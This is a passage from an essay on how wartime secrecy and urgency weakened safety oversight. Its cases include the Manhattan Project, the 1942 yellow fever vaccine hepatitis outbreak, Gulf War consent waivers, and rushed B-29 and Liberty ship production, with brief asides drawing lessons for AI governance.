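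Fear of scrutiny could also delay research. In June 1940 Briggs convened a technical group that included Szilard and Fermi, and opened by telling its members that it would dissolve after the meeting. He worried that if the government spent half a million dollars and the chain reaction failed, Congress might investigate, and it would look bad that foreigners had recommended the spending. By Szilard's account in *The Intellectual Migration*, this stopped American work on uranium for six months.

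Wartime security also kept the Manhattan Project hidden from Congress more effectively than from Soviet spies. The historian Alex Wellerstein, cited in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, argues that Groves worried especially that Congress would discover the project's budget and cut it, or investigate its leaders after the war. Congress as a whole never found out. Soviet spies made up fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. In his book on the subject, Holloway estimates that without this espionage the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb in 1951 or 1952 instead of 1949.

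### The Smyth Report and its missing sentence

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army released a history of the project by Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on it. Some of its sponsors believed that citizens of a democracy needed the facts. Thousands of scientists would soon go home and talk, and Groves also wanted a published account to mark the boundary between what they could discuss and what could put them in prison. Princeton University Press printed 60,000 copies of its edition, which sold out on the day of publication, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*.

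The Smyth Report gave legislators and the public their first real basis for questioning the project, but the people who ran the project had chosen its contents. Groves withheld technical details and released the general outline, including which methods of producing bomb material had worked. His critics thought the outline was the more valuable secret. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that the historian Michael Gordin mostly agrees with them, because Soviet engineers could use the Smyth Report as a checklist of problems to solve.

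The first printing included a sentence saying that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from running. This was the xenon build-up that DuPont's spare fuel channels had overcome. The sentence was removed from the September Princeton edition but appears in the Russian translation, as the American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed in 1948. Ord writes that Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and that the deletion alerted them to the problem. That may be true, but the British government's 1945 edition also kept the sentence, so a translator could have found it there without knowing that anyone had tried to remove it.

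The deleted fact also mattered for safety. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators withdrew too many control rods to overcome xenon buildup and restore the reactor's power, which helped set up the explosion. Classifying how a machine can fail keeps the information from rivals, but also from others who may later have to run a similar machine.

### Secret patents

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention. In July 1940 Congress allowed the Patent Office to issue secrecy orders for inventions whose disclosure might harm national defence. Each order withheld the patent and forbade the inventor to describe the invention or apply for protection abroad. Officials issued more than 11,000 of these orders during the Second World War, many in radar, electronics, cryptography and synthetic materials.

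The economist Daniel Gross used the programme to measure how compulsory secrecy affected invention. He compared inventions and technical fields that came under many orders with those that came under few or none, and tracked patenting in both groups before and after the war. Firms moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also held back commercial use of the restricted inventions and reduced the number of later inventions that built on them. But Gross also found signs that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view.

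Officials picked the inventions with the greatest military value, and demand for these would have changed in 1945 even without secrecy, which limits what the comparison can prove. The study also measures invention, so a decline in follow-on work is only indirect evidence about safety. The two are related, though, because an engineer who studies a design to improve it is likely to be among the first to notice its flaws.

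The Patent Office lifted most of the wartime secrecy orders soon after the war. Congress then made the power permanent with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it for as long as an agency says the national interest requires. In a declared war, an order lasts until a year after the fighting ends. Inventors can claim compensation. In recent years, more than 5,000 orders have been in force at a time, including many from earlier decades.

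Publicity can still get a secrecy order lifted. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received one for an encryption device he had developed at a university. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months.

### One Senate committee and two factories

In March 1941 the Senate set up a committee under Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, to investigate waste and corruption in defence contracts. It ran throughout the war and had subpoena powers and a staff that followed up letters from workers. Two of its inquiries in 1943 allow a comparison rare in this history, because the committee, chairman and powers were the same but the level of secrecy differed.

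The Senate's Truman Committee investigated a Wright Aeronautical plant at Lockland, Ohio, which made aircraft engines for the Army, after inspectors there complained that the company was passing defective parts. The committee's investigators found false tests and altered inspection records, and learned that Army officers had sided with the company against their own inspectors. The company and the War Department disputed the findings when the committee published them in the summer of 1943. The Army nevertheless changed its inspection arrangements, and a court-martial later convicted three officers of neglect of duty. Both the company and the Army already had inspectors at Lockland, but it took outside investigators to find that the safety review was not working.

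The second inquiry began when the committee's staff asked about Hanford, a huge and unexplained construction project near Pasco, Washington. On 17 June 1943 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told Truman by telephone that it was part of a secret development that only a handful of people knew about. Truman agreed at once to leave it alone. In 1944 he asked Stimson to let one trusted investigator look at the costs, but Stimson refused. Truman did not receive a full briefing on the bomb until April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president.

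Stimson and his colleagues told a few congressional leaders about the bomb in 1944, when the project needed money. Those leaders consented to the project more than they scrutinized it, and helped get the funds through Congress without debate.

Truman's staff might not have made Hanford safer. They were looking for wasteful spending, and might have missed the radioactive iodine that later drifted over neighbouring farms. They might even have attacked DuPont's spare fuel channels as extravagant. But they were effective at Lockland, where inspectors could write to someone outside the plant. At Hanford, a worker who took a complaint to a senator would have risked prosecution.

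### Dissent inside the project

With Congress excluded, only people who worked on the project could challenge its direction, and their superiors had discouraged such challenges from the start. In 1941 Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's chief adviser on military research, told the atomic scientists not to consider or suggest policy, which Roosevelt had reserved for a small committee. Ord regards this as a big mistake, because the scientists had thought harder than the politicians about what the weapon would do to the world.

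James Franck, a German Nobel laureate, had joined the Chicago laboratory on the understanding that he could present his views on the bomb's use to someone at the highest level. In June 1945 he and six colleagues, including Szilard, wrote the Franck Report. They argued that secrecy could not preserve an American monopoly for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would make it much harder to agree on international control. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before representatives of the United Nations.

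Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Stimson. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, left it for Stimson with a covering letter saying that it gave too little weight to the lives a quick victory would save. A few days later, a scientific panel considered the report's idea of a demonstration. Its members, Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer, were all leading parts of the project, and they reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

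Szilard then tried to reach the president directly. On 17 July, the day after the first bomb test, he and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the surrender terms in detail and refused them. Truman never saw it. Ord says it went through James Byrnes, the incoming Secretary of State, who opposed it. Most histories instead trace it up the Army's chain of command, where Groves held it until 1 August. Truman and Stimson had been at Potsdam for most of that time. By either route, the protest had to pass through officials committed to the project. Groves afterwards took action against Szilard and fired many of the signatories, and the Army kept the petition classified after the war.

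By late 1944, the Manhattan Project had lost its original justification. Many of its scientists had joined because they believed they were racing Germany to build a bomb, but German leaders had decided in 1942 against a full-scale attempt. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, resigned after learning late in 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. Security officers made him promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

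On a critical reading, the mistaken belief in a race brought nuclear weapons into the world years early, and secrecy kept the mistake from being corrected. Einstein came close to this view in 1947, when he said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail. Ord defends the scientists' judgement because Germany had started early, had the industrial capacity and was known to be interested. His defence is convincing for 1939 to 1942, when no one could have known what Germany would decide. It is much less convincing for the last months of 1944, when American intelligence officers were reading captured German papers and most of the people building the bomb had no way to learn what was in them. Outside scrutiny might have caught this error too, even though it concerned the enemy rather than the bomb's design.

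### Secrecy that protected officials

In 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission advised keeping human experiments secret, including the plutonium injections, because it feared embarrassment and lawsuits. Officials who classify documents as secret do not usually record such a reason, so outsiders can normally discover it only by reading the documents years later, as happened with *United States v. Reynolds*.

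In October 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the thirteen people on board. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, saying disclosure would endanger national security, and would not let the trial judge read the report in private. The judge therefore ruled for the widows. In March 1953, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court reversed the decision six to three. It held that the government may withhold evidence if there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, and that a judge should not automatically insist on seeing the evidence. None of the justices had read the report. The widows settled for less than the trial court had awarded them.

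The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the engineers found it in 2000. It recorded that the Air Force had failed to fit heat shields that its own orders required to reduce the risk of engine fires, and that nobody had properly briefed the civilians on emergency procedures. It contained no technical description of the secret equipment. The families asked the courts to reopen the case for fraud, and lost. In 2005 a federal appeals court found that the government's claim could be read as covering the workings of the B-29 itself, which might reasonably have seemed sensitive at the time. The report therefore does not prove that officials lied to the Supreme Court, but it shows that they withheld evidence of negligence from the families, who were best placed to pursue it. The precedent still lets the government withhold such evidence.

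The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, withheld safety findings that were not military secrets. In 1964 it asked scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory to update an earlier study of the worst accident a power reactor might have. Reactors had grown larger, and the new estimates of deaths and contaminated land were far worse than the old ones. The Commission decided not to publish them while it was trying to persuade utilities to build more plants. It released the papers in 1973, after critics of nuclear power threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

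## What happened to the approval of drugs and vaccines in wartime?

Review of drugs and vaccines weakened in some wars and strengthened in others. In 1942 a vaccine that had passed its maker's tests infected some 330,000 American soldiers with hepatitis, and the Army withdrew it about five weeks after the outbreak began. Congress tightened control of penicillin in 1945. During the 1991 Gulf War the military gave troops unapproved products under a rule that let it waive their consent. Congress later moved the power to waive consent from health officials to the president.

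### Hepatitis in the yellow fever vaccine

Yellow fever is a viral disease that mosquitoes spread in tropical Africa and America. In 1937 scientists at the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity in New York, developed a vaccine from a weakened live virus, and in 1940 the foundation agreed to supply it free to the American forces. The virus dies quickly in water or salt solution. *Jaundice in Army Personnel in the Western Region of the United States* (Sawyer, Meyer and colleagues, 1944) reports that the foundation's laboratory added human serum, the liquid left after blood clots, to keep enough of the virus alive to immunize people. The laboratory chose human serum because animal serum caused more reactions.

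A large batch contained about 80,000 doses and as much serum as 13 donors could give, so one infected donor might contaminate all of it. Technicians heated the serum for an hour in a water bath at 56°C, but they did not measure the temperature of the serum itself. They also checked for bacteria and injected samples into mice, guinea pigs and monkeys. None of these tests could detect hepatitis B, which nobody identified until the 1960s.

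There had been warnings. In 1938 two British doctors, Findlay and MacCallum, reported that 89 of about 3,100 people they had vaccinated developed jaundice (a yellowing of the skin and eyes caused by liver disease), usually two or three months later. In Brazil, three lots used in 1939 and 1940 led to more than 1,000 cases and at least 32 deaths, after which the laboratory there stopped using serum. *Mortality and Morbidity Among Military Personnel and Civilians During the 1930s* (Thomas, Lorenzetti and Spragins, 2013) traces such outbreaks to smallpox vaccinations in Germany in the 1880s and concludes that a thorough search of the literature would have prevented the disaster.

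The Rockefeller scientists knew about the British and Brazilian cases of jaundice after yellow fever vaccination but drew the wrong lesson from them. Investigators in both countries had mainly suspected a contaminated strain of the vaccine virus, and the British cases had stopped when doctors changed the strain but kept the serum. The scientists in New York therefore used a strain from Colombia, where doctors had vaccinated 600,000 people without trouble. Brazil's new serum-free vaccine had meanwhile caused encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, and switching to a little-tried product during a rush of orders seemed riskier than keeping the serum. A 1940 Soviet report contained better evidence against serum. Of 350 people who had received it in an inoculation against a different fever, 92 developed jaundice. But no medical library in New York had received that issue of the journal, apparently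 because of the war.

A modest precaution was still available, which was to watch donors for jaundice after they gave blood. The Colombian laboratory did this with prison volunteers for at least a month. New York was so short of serum that it usually used up each week's supply by the end of the next. After Pearl Harbor the armed forces decided to vaccinate all troops, including those who would never go near yellow fever, and monthly distribution rose from 270,000 doses in October 1941 to nearly 1.3 million in March 1942. One donor, a physician, had left hospital after an attack of jaundice less than six weeks before donating. He later said that his eyes were still yellow when he gave blood.

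Jaundice broke out in Army camps in March 1942. On 20 March the Army's surgeon general ordered Wilbur Sawyer of the Rockefeller Foundation and two other scientists to California. They compared cases by vaccine lot. Nearly all the lots came from the same seed virus, yet nine lots that made up 15% of the Army's doses accounted for 88% of the reported cases. This suggested that the cause was the serum in the vaccine, which differed from lot to lot. The Navy used vaccine from the same laboratory and had no outbreak, but it had received hardly any of the bad lots. Of 271 sailors who were vaccinated from a bad lot, 31 fell ill.

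The three worst lots had only one ingredient in common that other lots lacked, which was serum from 24 donors who gave blood on 30 January 1942. Investigators reached 20 of them and found one who had had jaundice a year earlier. His serum had also gone into a previous bad lot. Sawyer and colleagues stress that every highly contaminated lot seemed to contain serum from someone with a history of jaundice, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. About 6% of the donors had such a history, so the chance that a group of 30 would include at least one of them is

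1 − 0.94³⁰ ≈ 84%.

Another 18 lots caused milder outbreaks, although none of their donors whom investigators reached remembered having jaundice. The comparison between lots is more convincing, as are later experiments in which doctors gave volunteers the disease by injecting them with patients' serum.

On 13 April the team advised the Army to suspend all lots numbered above 330 for two months. Two days later the surgeon general stopped all use of the foundation's vaccine. The Army switched to vaccine from the federal Public Health Service and limited vaccination to people bound for infected areas. The foundation removed serum from its product and resumed distribution in June. It also cut its lots to between 30,000 and 40,000 doses and held back half of each for three months, in case the first recipients fell ill. These changes made the safety check stricter but could not help anyone already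 infected. Because the illness took two to five months to appear, weekly cases kept rising until late June.

The inquiry was hardly independent. Thomas and colleagues report that Sawyer and his colleague Johannes Bauer had decided to keep using serum, and Bauer then compiled most of the inquiry's account of the vaccine. The report identified the foundation's own product as the cause, probably because the figures made any other cause hard to defend. It was more lenient about the decision to keep using serum, calling the earlier evidence against serum "not at all convincing".

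The Army admitted 49,233 hepatitis patients to hospital in 1942, nearly all of them because of the vaccine, and 84 died. Patients stayed for an average of 49 days, and Thomas and colleagues calculate that the Army lost the equivalent of two and a half divisions. *A serologic follow-up of the 1942 epidemic of post-vaccination hepatitis* (Seeff and colleagues, 1987) reports blood tests of 597 veterans. Antibodies to hepatitis B were found in 97% of those who had received the suspect vaccine and developed jaundice, 76% of those who had received it and stayed well, and 13% of those who had received the serum-free version. Only one of the veterans tested still carried the virus. The paper estimates that about 330,000 people may have been infected, which means that doctors in 1942 saw roughly one case in seven.

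### Penicillin under central control

The US government restricted civilian access to penicillin during World War II. In 1942 it put Chester Keefer, a Boston physician, in charge of a committee that decided which civilians would receive the tiny amounts available for research. The War Production Board, which controlled scarce materials, took over the whole supply in 1943 and sent most of it to the armed forces. Families begged Keefer for the drug, and newspapers took up their cases. His committee gave it mainly to patients with infections that doctors still had something to learn about. Physicians at selected hospitals received penicillin free and had to report on each patient.

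By August 1943 the committee had published results for 500 patients, showing which infections responded and at what doses. The doctors had no control group, but penicillin worked so well against some infections that the evidence was convincing anyway. Because the drug was scarce, the committee could require doctors to report their results in exchange for it, which a company selling it freely could not have done.

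Central control also spread one committee's mistakes. Penicillin gave poor early results against subacute bacterial endocarditis, a heart infection that was almost always fatal, so Keefer's committee stopped supplying it for that disease. Leo Loewe, a doctor in Brooklyn, obtained some directly from the manufacturer Pfizer, gave much larger doses and saved patients. The committee then changed its policy. Loewe was able to correct the mistake because he had a second source of the drug and could publish his results.

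Early penicillin varied in strength and purity, and the FDA tested it for the government during the war. In July 1945, while Japan was still fighting, Congress required the agency to certify every batch as safe and effective before sale. Manufacturers paid for the tests through fees. The rule was unusually strict, since makers of most other new drugs had to show only that their products were safe until 1962, when Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness for new drugs in general.

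The war was only one reason for the stricter review. Congress had already required batch certification of insulin in December 1941, when a patent that let the University of Toronto control its quality was about to expire, and that law served as the model. Wartime purchasing contributed by giving the FDA experience in testing penicillin and giving the government a strong interest in its quality, since weak batches would have left wounded soldiers without effective treatment.

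### Consent in the Gulf War

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American commanders feared that it would use nerve gas and biological weapons. The military had two products that might help, but the FDA had approved neither for the purpose. One was a vaccine against botulinum toxin. The other was pyridostigmine bromide, a pill that doctors had long prescribed for a muscle disease. Nerve agents kill by permanently disabling an enzyme that controls signals from nerves to muscles. Pyridostigmine shields some of that enzyme from the agent by binding to it temporarily. The pill helps only if the soldier also takes antidotes after exposure.

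People taking an unapproved drug normally have to give informed consent. A 1962 law made an exception where consent was "not feasible", and the FDA's interim rule of 21 December 1990 extended that exception to combat. The rule took effect immediately because of the military build-up in the Gulf. Under the procedure described in *The History of the Interim Rule*, a chapter in a RAND Corporation study, a senior defence health official applied in writing for a waiver. The head of the FDA then decided whether consent was infeasible for a specific operation involving combat or the immediate threat of it. A review board, which could be the military's own, also had to approve. The FDA later explained that a waiver ended when it expired or when the Defense Department reported that the operation was over, whichever came first.

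The department argued that soldiers who refused protection could endanger others as well as themselves. This argument is serious for a proven treatment but weaker for an unproven one, because nobody could be sure that soldiers who complied would be any safer. The FDA kept a shortened review of the products but waived the soldier's right to refuse them, which was the individual's check.

On 11 January 1991, six days before the air war began, the advocacy group Public Citizen sued on behalf of a soldier in the Gulf. Judge Stanley Harris rejected the case, *Doe v. Sullivan* (1991), on 31 January, during the bombing. He held that courts could not review the decision, and said he would have deferred to the FDA even if they could. In July, after the war had ended, an appeals court ruled that courts could review the decision but found that the FDA had acted within its powers.

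Public Citizen also alleges that the military failed to tell the FDA that pyridostigmine could make the antidotes less effective against the nerve agents sarin and VX. The group was a party to the dispute, but later events give its complaint some support. In 2003 the FDA approved the pill for use only against another nerve agent, soman, based on animal experiments. United Nations inspectors who examined Iraq's arsenal after the war had found large stocks of sarin weapons but none filled with soman.

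The Defense Department estimated that about 250,000 troops took the pills. About 8,000 received the botulinum vaccine. Commanders eventually decided to make the vaccine voluntary, but several veterans told Senate committee staff that they had been ordered to take experimental vaccines or face prison, according to *Military Human Experimentation*, a repost of what appears to be the staff's report. The FDA had required the military to give troops an information sheet about the pills, but many never saw it. Soldiers took the pills themselves when their commanders told them to, and few units recorded how many each soldier took.

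Those missing records still matter because many Gulf veterans developed lasting fatigue, pain and memory problems, and review bodies have disagreed about whether pyridostigmine is to blame. A RAND review in 1999 could not rule the drug out as a cause. In 2000 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, found too little evidence to say whether it had long-term effects. In 2008 a federal advisory committee on Gulf War illness concluded that pyridostigmine and pesticides were causes. An Institute of Medicine review in 2010 did not accept that conclusion.

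The advisory committee and the Institute's panels disagreed partly over what should count as evidence. The committee gave considerable weight to animal experiments, whereas the panels relied mainly on studies of people. In those studies, researchers usually had to ask veterans years later how many pills they had taken, and sick people may try harder to remember than healthy people. In 1985, by contrast, researchers could still use Army and veterans' records to identify men who had received contaminated lots of yellow fever vaccine in 1942, according to Grantome, a database of research grants. Better records in the Gulf might not have settled the question, but they would have removed one of the main reasons for doubt.

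### How the law answered

In October 1998, Congress took the power to waive troops' consent away from the head of the FDA and gave it to the president alone, under section 1107(f) of Title 10 of the US Code, as the FDA noted when it withdrew its interim rule. The president could waive consent if obtaining it was infeasible, against the recipients' interests or against national security, according to the FDA's new rule of 1999. These grounds are broad enough that a president who wanted a waiver could probably meet one of them. The protection comes mostly from making one elected person responsible for the decision, an arrangement that could also work for AI. No president is known to have granted such a waiver.

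A lawsuit over anthrax vaccination soon tested the law. In 1998 the Defense Department had begun compulsory vaccination against anthrax, a bacterium that can be used as a weapon. The vaccine had been licensed since 1970, but the main trial behind it had followed mill workers who mostly risked catching anthrax through the skin. Too few had inhaled it to show whether the vaccine protected against inhaled anthrax, the main danger in an attack. Six people covered by the programme sued in 2003. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Doe v. Rumsfeld*, they claimed that the department was using a drug for an unapproved purpose without their consent or a presidential waiver.

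Judge Emmet Sullivan agreed in December 2003 and halted compulsory vaccination, although American troops were fighting in Iraq. Eight days later the FDA declared that the licence did cover inhaled anthrax. This speed suggests that a regulator can come under pressure to rescue a military programme. In October 2004 Sullivan struck down the FDA's decision because the agency had not properly consulted the public, and he stopped the programme again.

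Congress had meanwhile established emergency use authorization through the Project BioShield Act of 2004, which lets the FDA allow an unapproved product during a declared emergency. The agency must find that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. "May be effective" is a much lower standard than ordinary approval requires. Recipients must be told that they can refuse the product, and only the president can remove that option for troops.

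The FDA issued its first emergency use authorization in January 2005, for the anthrax vaccine. Vaccination resumed but was voluntary, and about half of the troops offered the vaccine declined it. In December 2005, after public comment, the FDA again found that the vaccine worked against inhaled anthrax. The Defense Department later made it compulsory again for troops in high-risk areas, and the courts upheld that decision. The lawsuits forced the FDA to explain its reasoning in public and gave troops a choice for more than a year.

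In 2017 members of the congressional defence committees tried to let the Defense Department review and authorize unapproved products for troops without the FDA. They complained that the FDA was too slow, especially over freeze-dried plasma, which medics can carry without refrigeration and which allied armies already used. The FDA and its supporters in Congress objected, and a compromise law that December left the decision with the agency but required it to speed up work on the military's priorities. The FDA authorized the use of French freeze-dried plasma in July 2018.

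During the COVID-19 pandemic, troops also kept the right to refuse the new vaccines while they had only emergency authorization. The Defense Department made vaccination compulsory on 24 August 2021, the day after the FDA fully approved the first COVID-19 vaccine.

### Why drugs may be the best case

Wartime safety review probably came close to its best with drugs and vaccines, because they had an established regulator, which most strategic technologies lack. The FDA existed before each of these wars and had its own laws, staff and supporters. When the military wanted an exception in 1990, it had to ask the FDA in writing, whereas the Manhattan Project had no such agency to ask. The FDA granted the exception, but did so through a public rule that others could challenge and eventually replace.

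Harm from a drug is also relatively easy to count. Thousands of people receive the same product while others do not, and in 1942 doctors could use lot numbers to compare these groups within weeks. Such comparisons require good records, as the Gulf War showed, and they work poorly for slow or invisible harm. Brazil had vaccinated 1.3 million people over two years without seeing any jaundice before its outbreak in 1939, and Sawyer and colleagues admitted that even this was too short a trial.

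A soldier ordered to take an unapproved drug has a personal complaint that a judge can hear, and the main evidence is often public. In the Reynolds case, by contrast, the government withheld the accident report that the families needed to prove negligence. Even so, courts helped soldiers most when the danger was not immediate. Judge Sullivan stopped a programme meant to protect them from an attack that might never come, whereas Judge Harris would not interfere while commanders were preparing for nerve gas. Soldiers are also unlikely to be compensated, because the Supreme Court decided in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that they cannot sue the government for injuries arising from their military service.

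## What happened to the testing of aircraft, ships and equipment bought in a hurry?

Military equipment seldom has a regulator like the FDA. The service that orders a bomber or a ship usually also decides how thoroughly to test it, and services at war have often started mass production before testing ended. Officials call this concurrency. It saves time because the factories are ready as soon as the design works. But if the tests reveal a fault, every copy already built will have it, and mechanics must fix them all.

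### The B-29 bomber

The B-29 Superfortress was an American long-range bomber with pressurized cabins and remotely controlled guns. The Army approved Boeing's design in September 1940, ordered 250 aircraft a year later and doubled the order six months after that, according to King Air Magazine (2016). The first prototype did not fly until September 1942. *A Case Study in Modernization* (Prichard, 2022), an Air Force history, calls it risky to order the aircraft before designing and testing a prototype. Air Force Magazine (2012) estimates that each of the bomber's major features might ordinarily have taken five years to test. Boeing and its suppliers developed them all at once because President Roosevelt had promised the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek that American bombers would strike Japan.

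The engine caused the most trouble. It was made by Wright Aeronautical, whose Ohio plant the Truman Committee investigated in 1943. The engines frequently failed or caught fire on test flights between September and December 1942, according to a U.S. Air Force history. The second prototype had an engine fire on its first flight, and Boeing's chief test pilot, Eddie Allen, barely got it back to the airfield. By 18 February 1943 the prototype had made eight flights totaling less than seven and a half hours, according to This Day in Aviation's *18 February 1943*. On its ninth flight, that day, fire spread from the engines into the wings, and the aircraft crashed into a meat-packing plant in Seattle. Allen, his crew and about 20 people on the ground died, though accounts differ on the number.

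Testing then improved. Robbins, who flew the first prototype for Boeing, recalls in *The XB-29* that it made 24 flights without an engine failure in the five and a half weeks to 28 October 1943. But these flights came to only 72 hours on one carefully maintained aircraft, and the factories were already delivering production models.

To keep the assembly lines moving, the Army accepted unfinished B-29 bombers and sent them elsewhere to be modified. In March 1944 General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, went to Kansas to see the first group leave for Asia and found none of its aircraft ready. Aeronautics Magazine's *More Expensive Than the Manhattan Project*, a popular account, says that only 16 of the 97 bombers built so far could fly and that each needed 54 changes. Boeing sent over 600 mechanics, who worked largely outdoors in the snow, and most of the bombers had left by mid-April.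 Several crashed on the way to India when their engines overheated. On the first combat mission, against Bangkok in June, the Army lost five B-29s, none of them to enemy fire.

According to HistoryNet, 414 B-29s were lost while bombing Japan, 147 to anti-aircraft guns and fighters and 267 to engine fires, mechanical failures, take-off crashes and other operational causes. Skipped tests can't explain all 267, because heavily loaded aircraft flying some 3,000 miles over open sea would have had accidents anyway. Accidents and other non-combat causes accounted for almost half of all Army Air Forces aircraft lost overseas. The B-29's share was higher, at nearly two-thirds, but not drastically so.

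The strategic case for accepting these losses is that the B-29 was the only American bomber that could carry a useful load from the Mariana Islands to Japan and back. American forces captured the islands in the summer of 1944, and B-29s began bombing Tokyo from there in November. They later mined Japanese shipping lanes and dropped the atomic bombs. Another year of testing would have delayed these operations while the war continued. The case also depends on how much the bombing shortened the war, which historians still dispute, and on how one weighs the hundreds of thousands of civilians it killed.

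The rush to have bombers ready by the spring of 1944 is harder to defend. The deadline was meant to keep a promise to bomb Japan from China, where crews had to fly in their own fuel over the Himalayas. After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey, the government's own assessment, concluded that the raids from China had been too light and too inaccurate to achieve much. Crews there learned things about the engines that helped them later, but they could have learned at least some of this in Kansas.

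The Army had also ordered a rival bomber, the B-32, in case the B-29 failed. But the B-29's most dangerous fault was in its engine, and the B-32 used the same one.

### The Liberty ships

The Liberty ship was a plain cargo vessel that the United States built to replace ships sunk by German submarines. The design was based on an old-fashioned British steamer, but American yards mostly welded the hulls instead of riveting them, because welding was faster and quick to learn. Sixteen yards delivered 2,699 of the ships in four years, according to a 1999 working paper by the economist Peter Thompson. The average time a ship spent on the slipway fell by 80% between a yard's first round of ships and its tenth, according to Naval Gazing (2021), a naval history blog. One yard launched a ship less than five days after laying its keel, for publicity.

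Some of the hulls cracked. In January 1943 the *Schenectady*, a new welded tanker, broke almost in two while moored in calm water at Portland, Oregon. That April the Secretary of the Navy appointed a board of investigation. Its final report in 1946 covered 4,694 welded merchant ships, of which 970, or about one in five, had fractured. In 25 of them the deck or bottom had broken right across. Eight ships sank or had to be abandoned, and 26 people died.

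The board blamed the fractures on notches in the structure and on steel that was too sensitive to notches. Cracks typically began at a sharp corner, such as that of a cargo hatch, or at a flaw in a weld. The steel turned brittle in cold water, and a crack could then run through the whole hull because a welded ship has no riveted joints to stop it. Yards rounded the hatch corners and riveted straps across the decks to stop cracks, and fractures became rarer.

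Inspectors checked the steel for strength, but the standards did not require them to check how well it resisted cracking in the cold, so nobody had waived a test that would have caught the problem. The haste was harmful because yards used a fairly new method on hundreds of hulls before the first few had spent enough winters at sea to reveal the fault. The board's work then led to stricter standards for ship steel, which strengthened review, but only after most of the ships had been launched.

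The inquiry also helped to found fracture mechanics, the study of how cracks spread. George Irwin, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, built on a theory that the British engineer A. A. Griffith had developed for glass. In a wide plate under a stress σ, with a crack of length 2a, the intensity of stress at the crack's tip is

K = σ√(πa).

A crack spreads when K reaches a limit that depends on the material and its temperature. A crack four times as long therefore needs only half the stress to spread, and cold weather can spread a crack that was harmless in summer. Engineers now use this relation to decide how large a crack an aircraft or pressure vessel can safely have between inspections.

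Economists had long cited the Liberty yards as an example of learning by doing, in which workers need fewer hours per ship as they gain experience. Using wartime records, Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that part of the measured productivity gain came from a decline in quality. A 1997 version of the paper looks closely at Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles, and measures quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew. Heavier investment in equipment explained more of the gain that others had credited to experience.

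Even so, building the ships quickly was probably the right decision. German submarines sank more than a thousand Allied merchant ships in 1942 alone, and slower, more careful building would have left the Allies short of cargo space when they most needed it. The builders expected a Liberty ship to last five years, but many were still in service in the 1960s, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade*.

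### Who may put off a test, and for how long?

Eleven days after Pearl Harbor, Congress gave American officials the legal power to buy at this speed. Title II of the First War Powers Act let the president authorize agencies to make and change contracts without regard to the usual contracting laws, whenever he thought this would help the war effort. Roosevelt delegated the power to the War and Navy Departments and the Maritime Commission, which ran the Liberty ship programme. The power was due to expire no later than six months after the war.

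Although the Act did not mention tests, an officer with a free hand over contracts could accept goods before testing was finished, because military testing then depended mostly on contract terms and the services' own regulations. There was no deadline for doing the tests afterwards.

Public Law 85-804 made a similar power permanent in 1958. It applies during any national emergency declared by Congress or the president, and for six months afterwards. Presidents have kept at least one emergency in force for decades, so in practice the power is always available. Senior officials must sign the larger commitments, and Congress receives advance notice of the largest. This law also concerns contracts, not tests, but agencies use it to promise that the government will pay if unusually hazardous work goes wrong, which gives companies less financial reason to look for faults.

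Congress wrote the main testing requirements into law in the 1980s, with exceptions. A major weapon normally cannot enter full production until testers have tried it under realistic conditions. Armoured vehicles and other systems that protect their crews must also go through live-fire tests, in which testers shoot at them or blow them up. The defense secretary can waive the most complete form of live-fire testing by explaining the decision to Congress. In a war or mobilization, the president can suspend the live-fire law entirely.

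A 2002 law, since amended several times, goes further. If the defense secretary states in writing that troops urgently need an item to prevent combat casualties, the secretary may waive rules on testing and contracting. The item must still undergo a quick operational assessment, and whoever decides on deployment must be told of any deficiencies, but it can be deployed despite them. Testers can complete their evaluation later using records from the field. Under the Pentagon's rules, an urgent purchase should reach troops within two years, and about a year after it enters service an official should decide whether to scrap it, keep it for the current conflict or adopt it permanently.

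This last step is the closest these rules come to setting a deadline for catching up on review. However, it covers whether the military still wants the equipment, not whether the equipment is safe.

### Nimrod XV230 and the test that never came

One hurried modification to a British aircraft can be followed for a quarter of a century, which is rare. RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance and patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to find out why. According to his summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel had ignited on a hot air duct next to one of the tanks. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during in-flight refuelling, although a leaking coupling remained "a realistic possibility", as quoted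 in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

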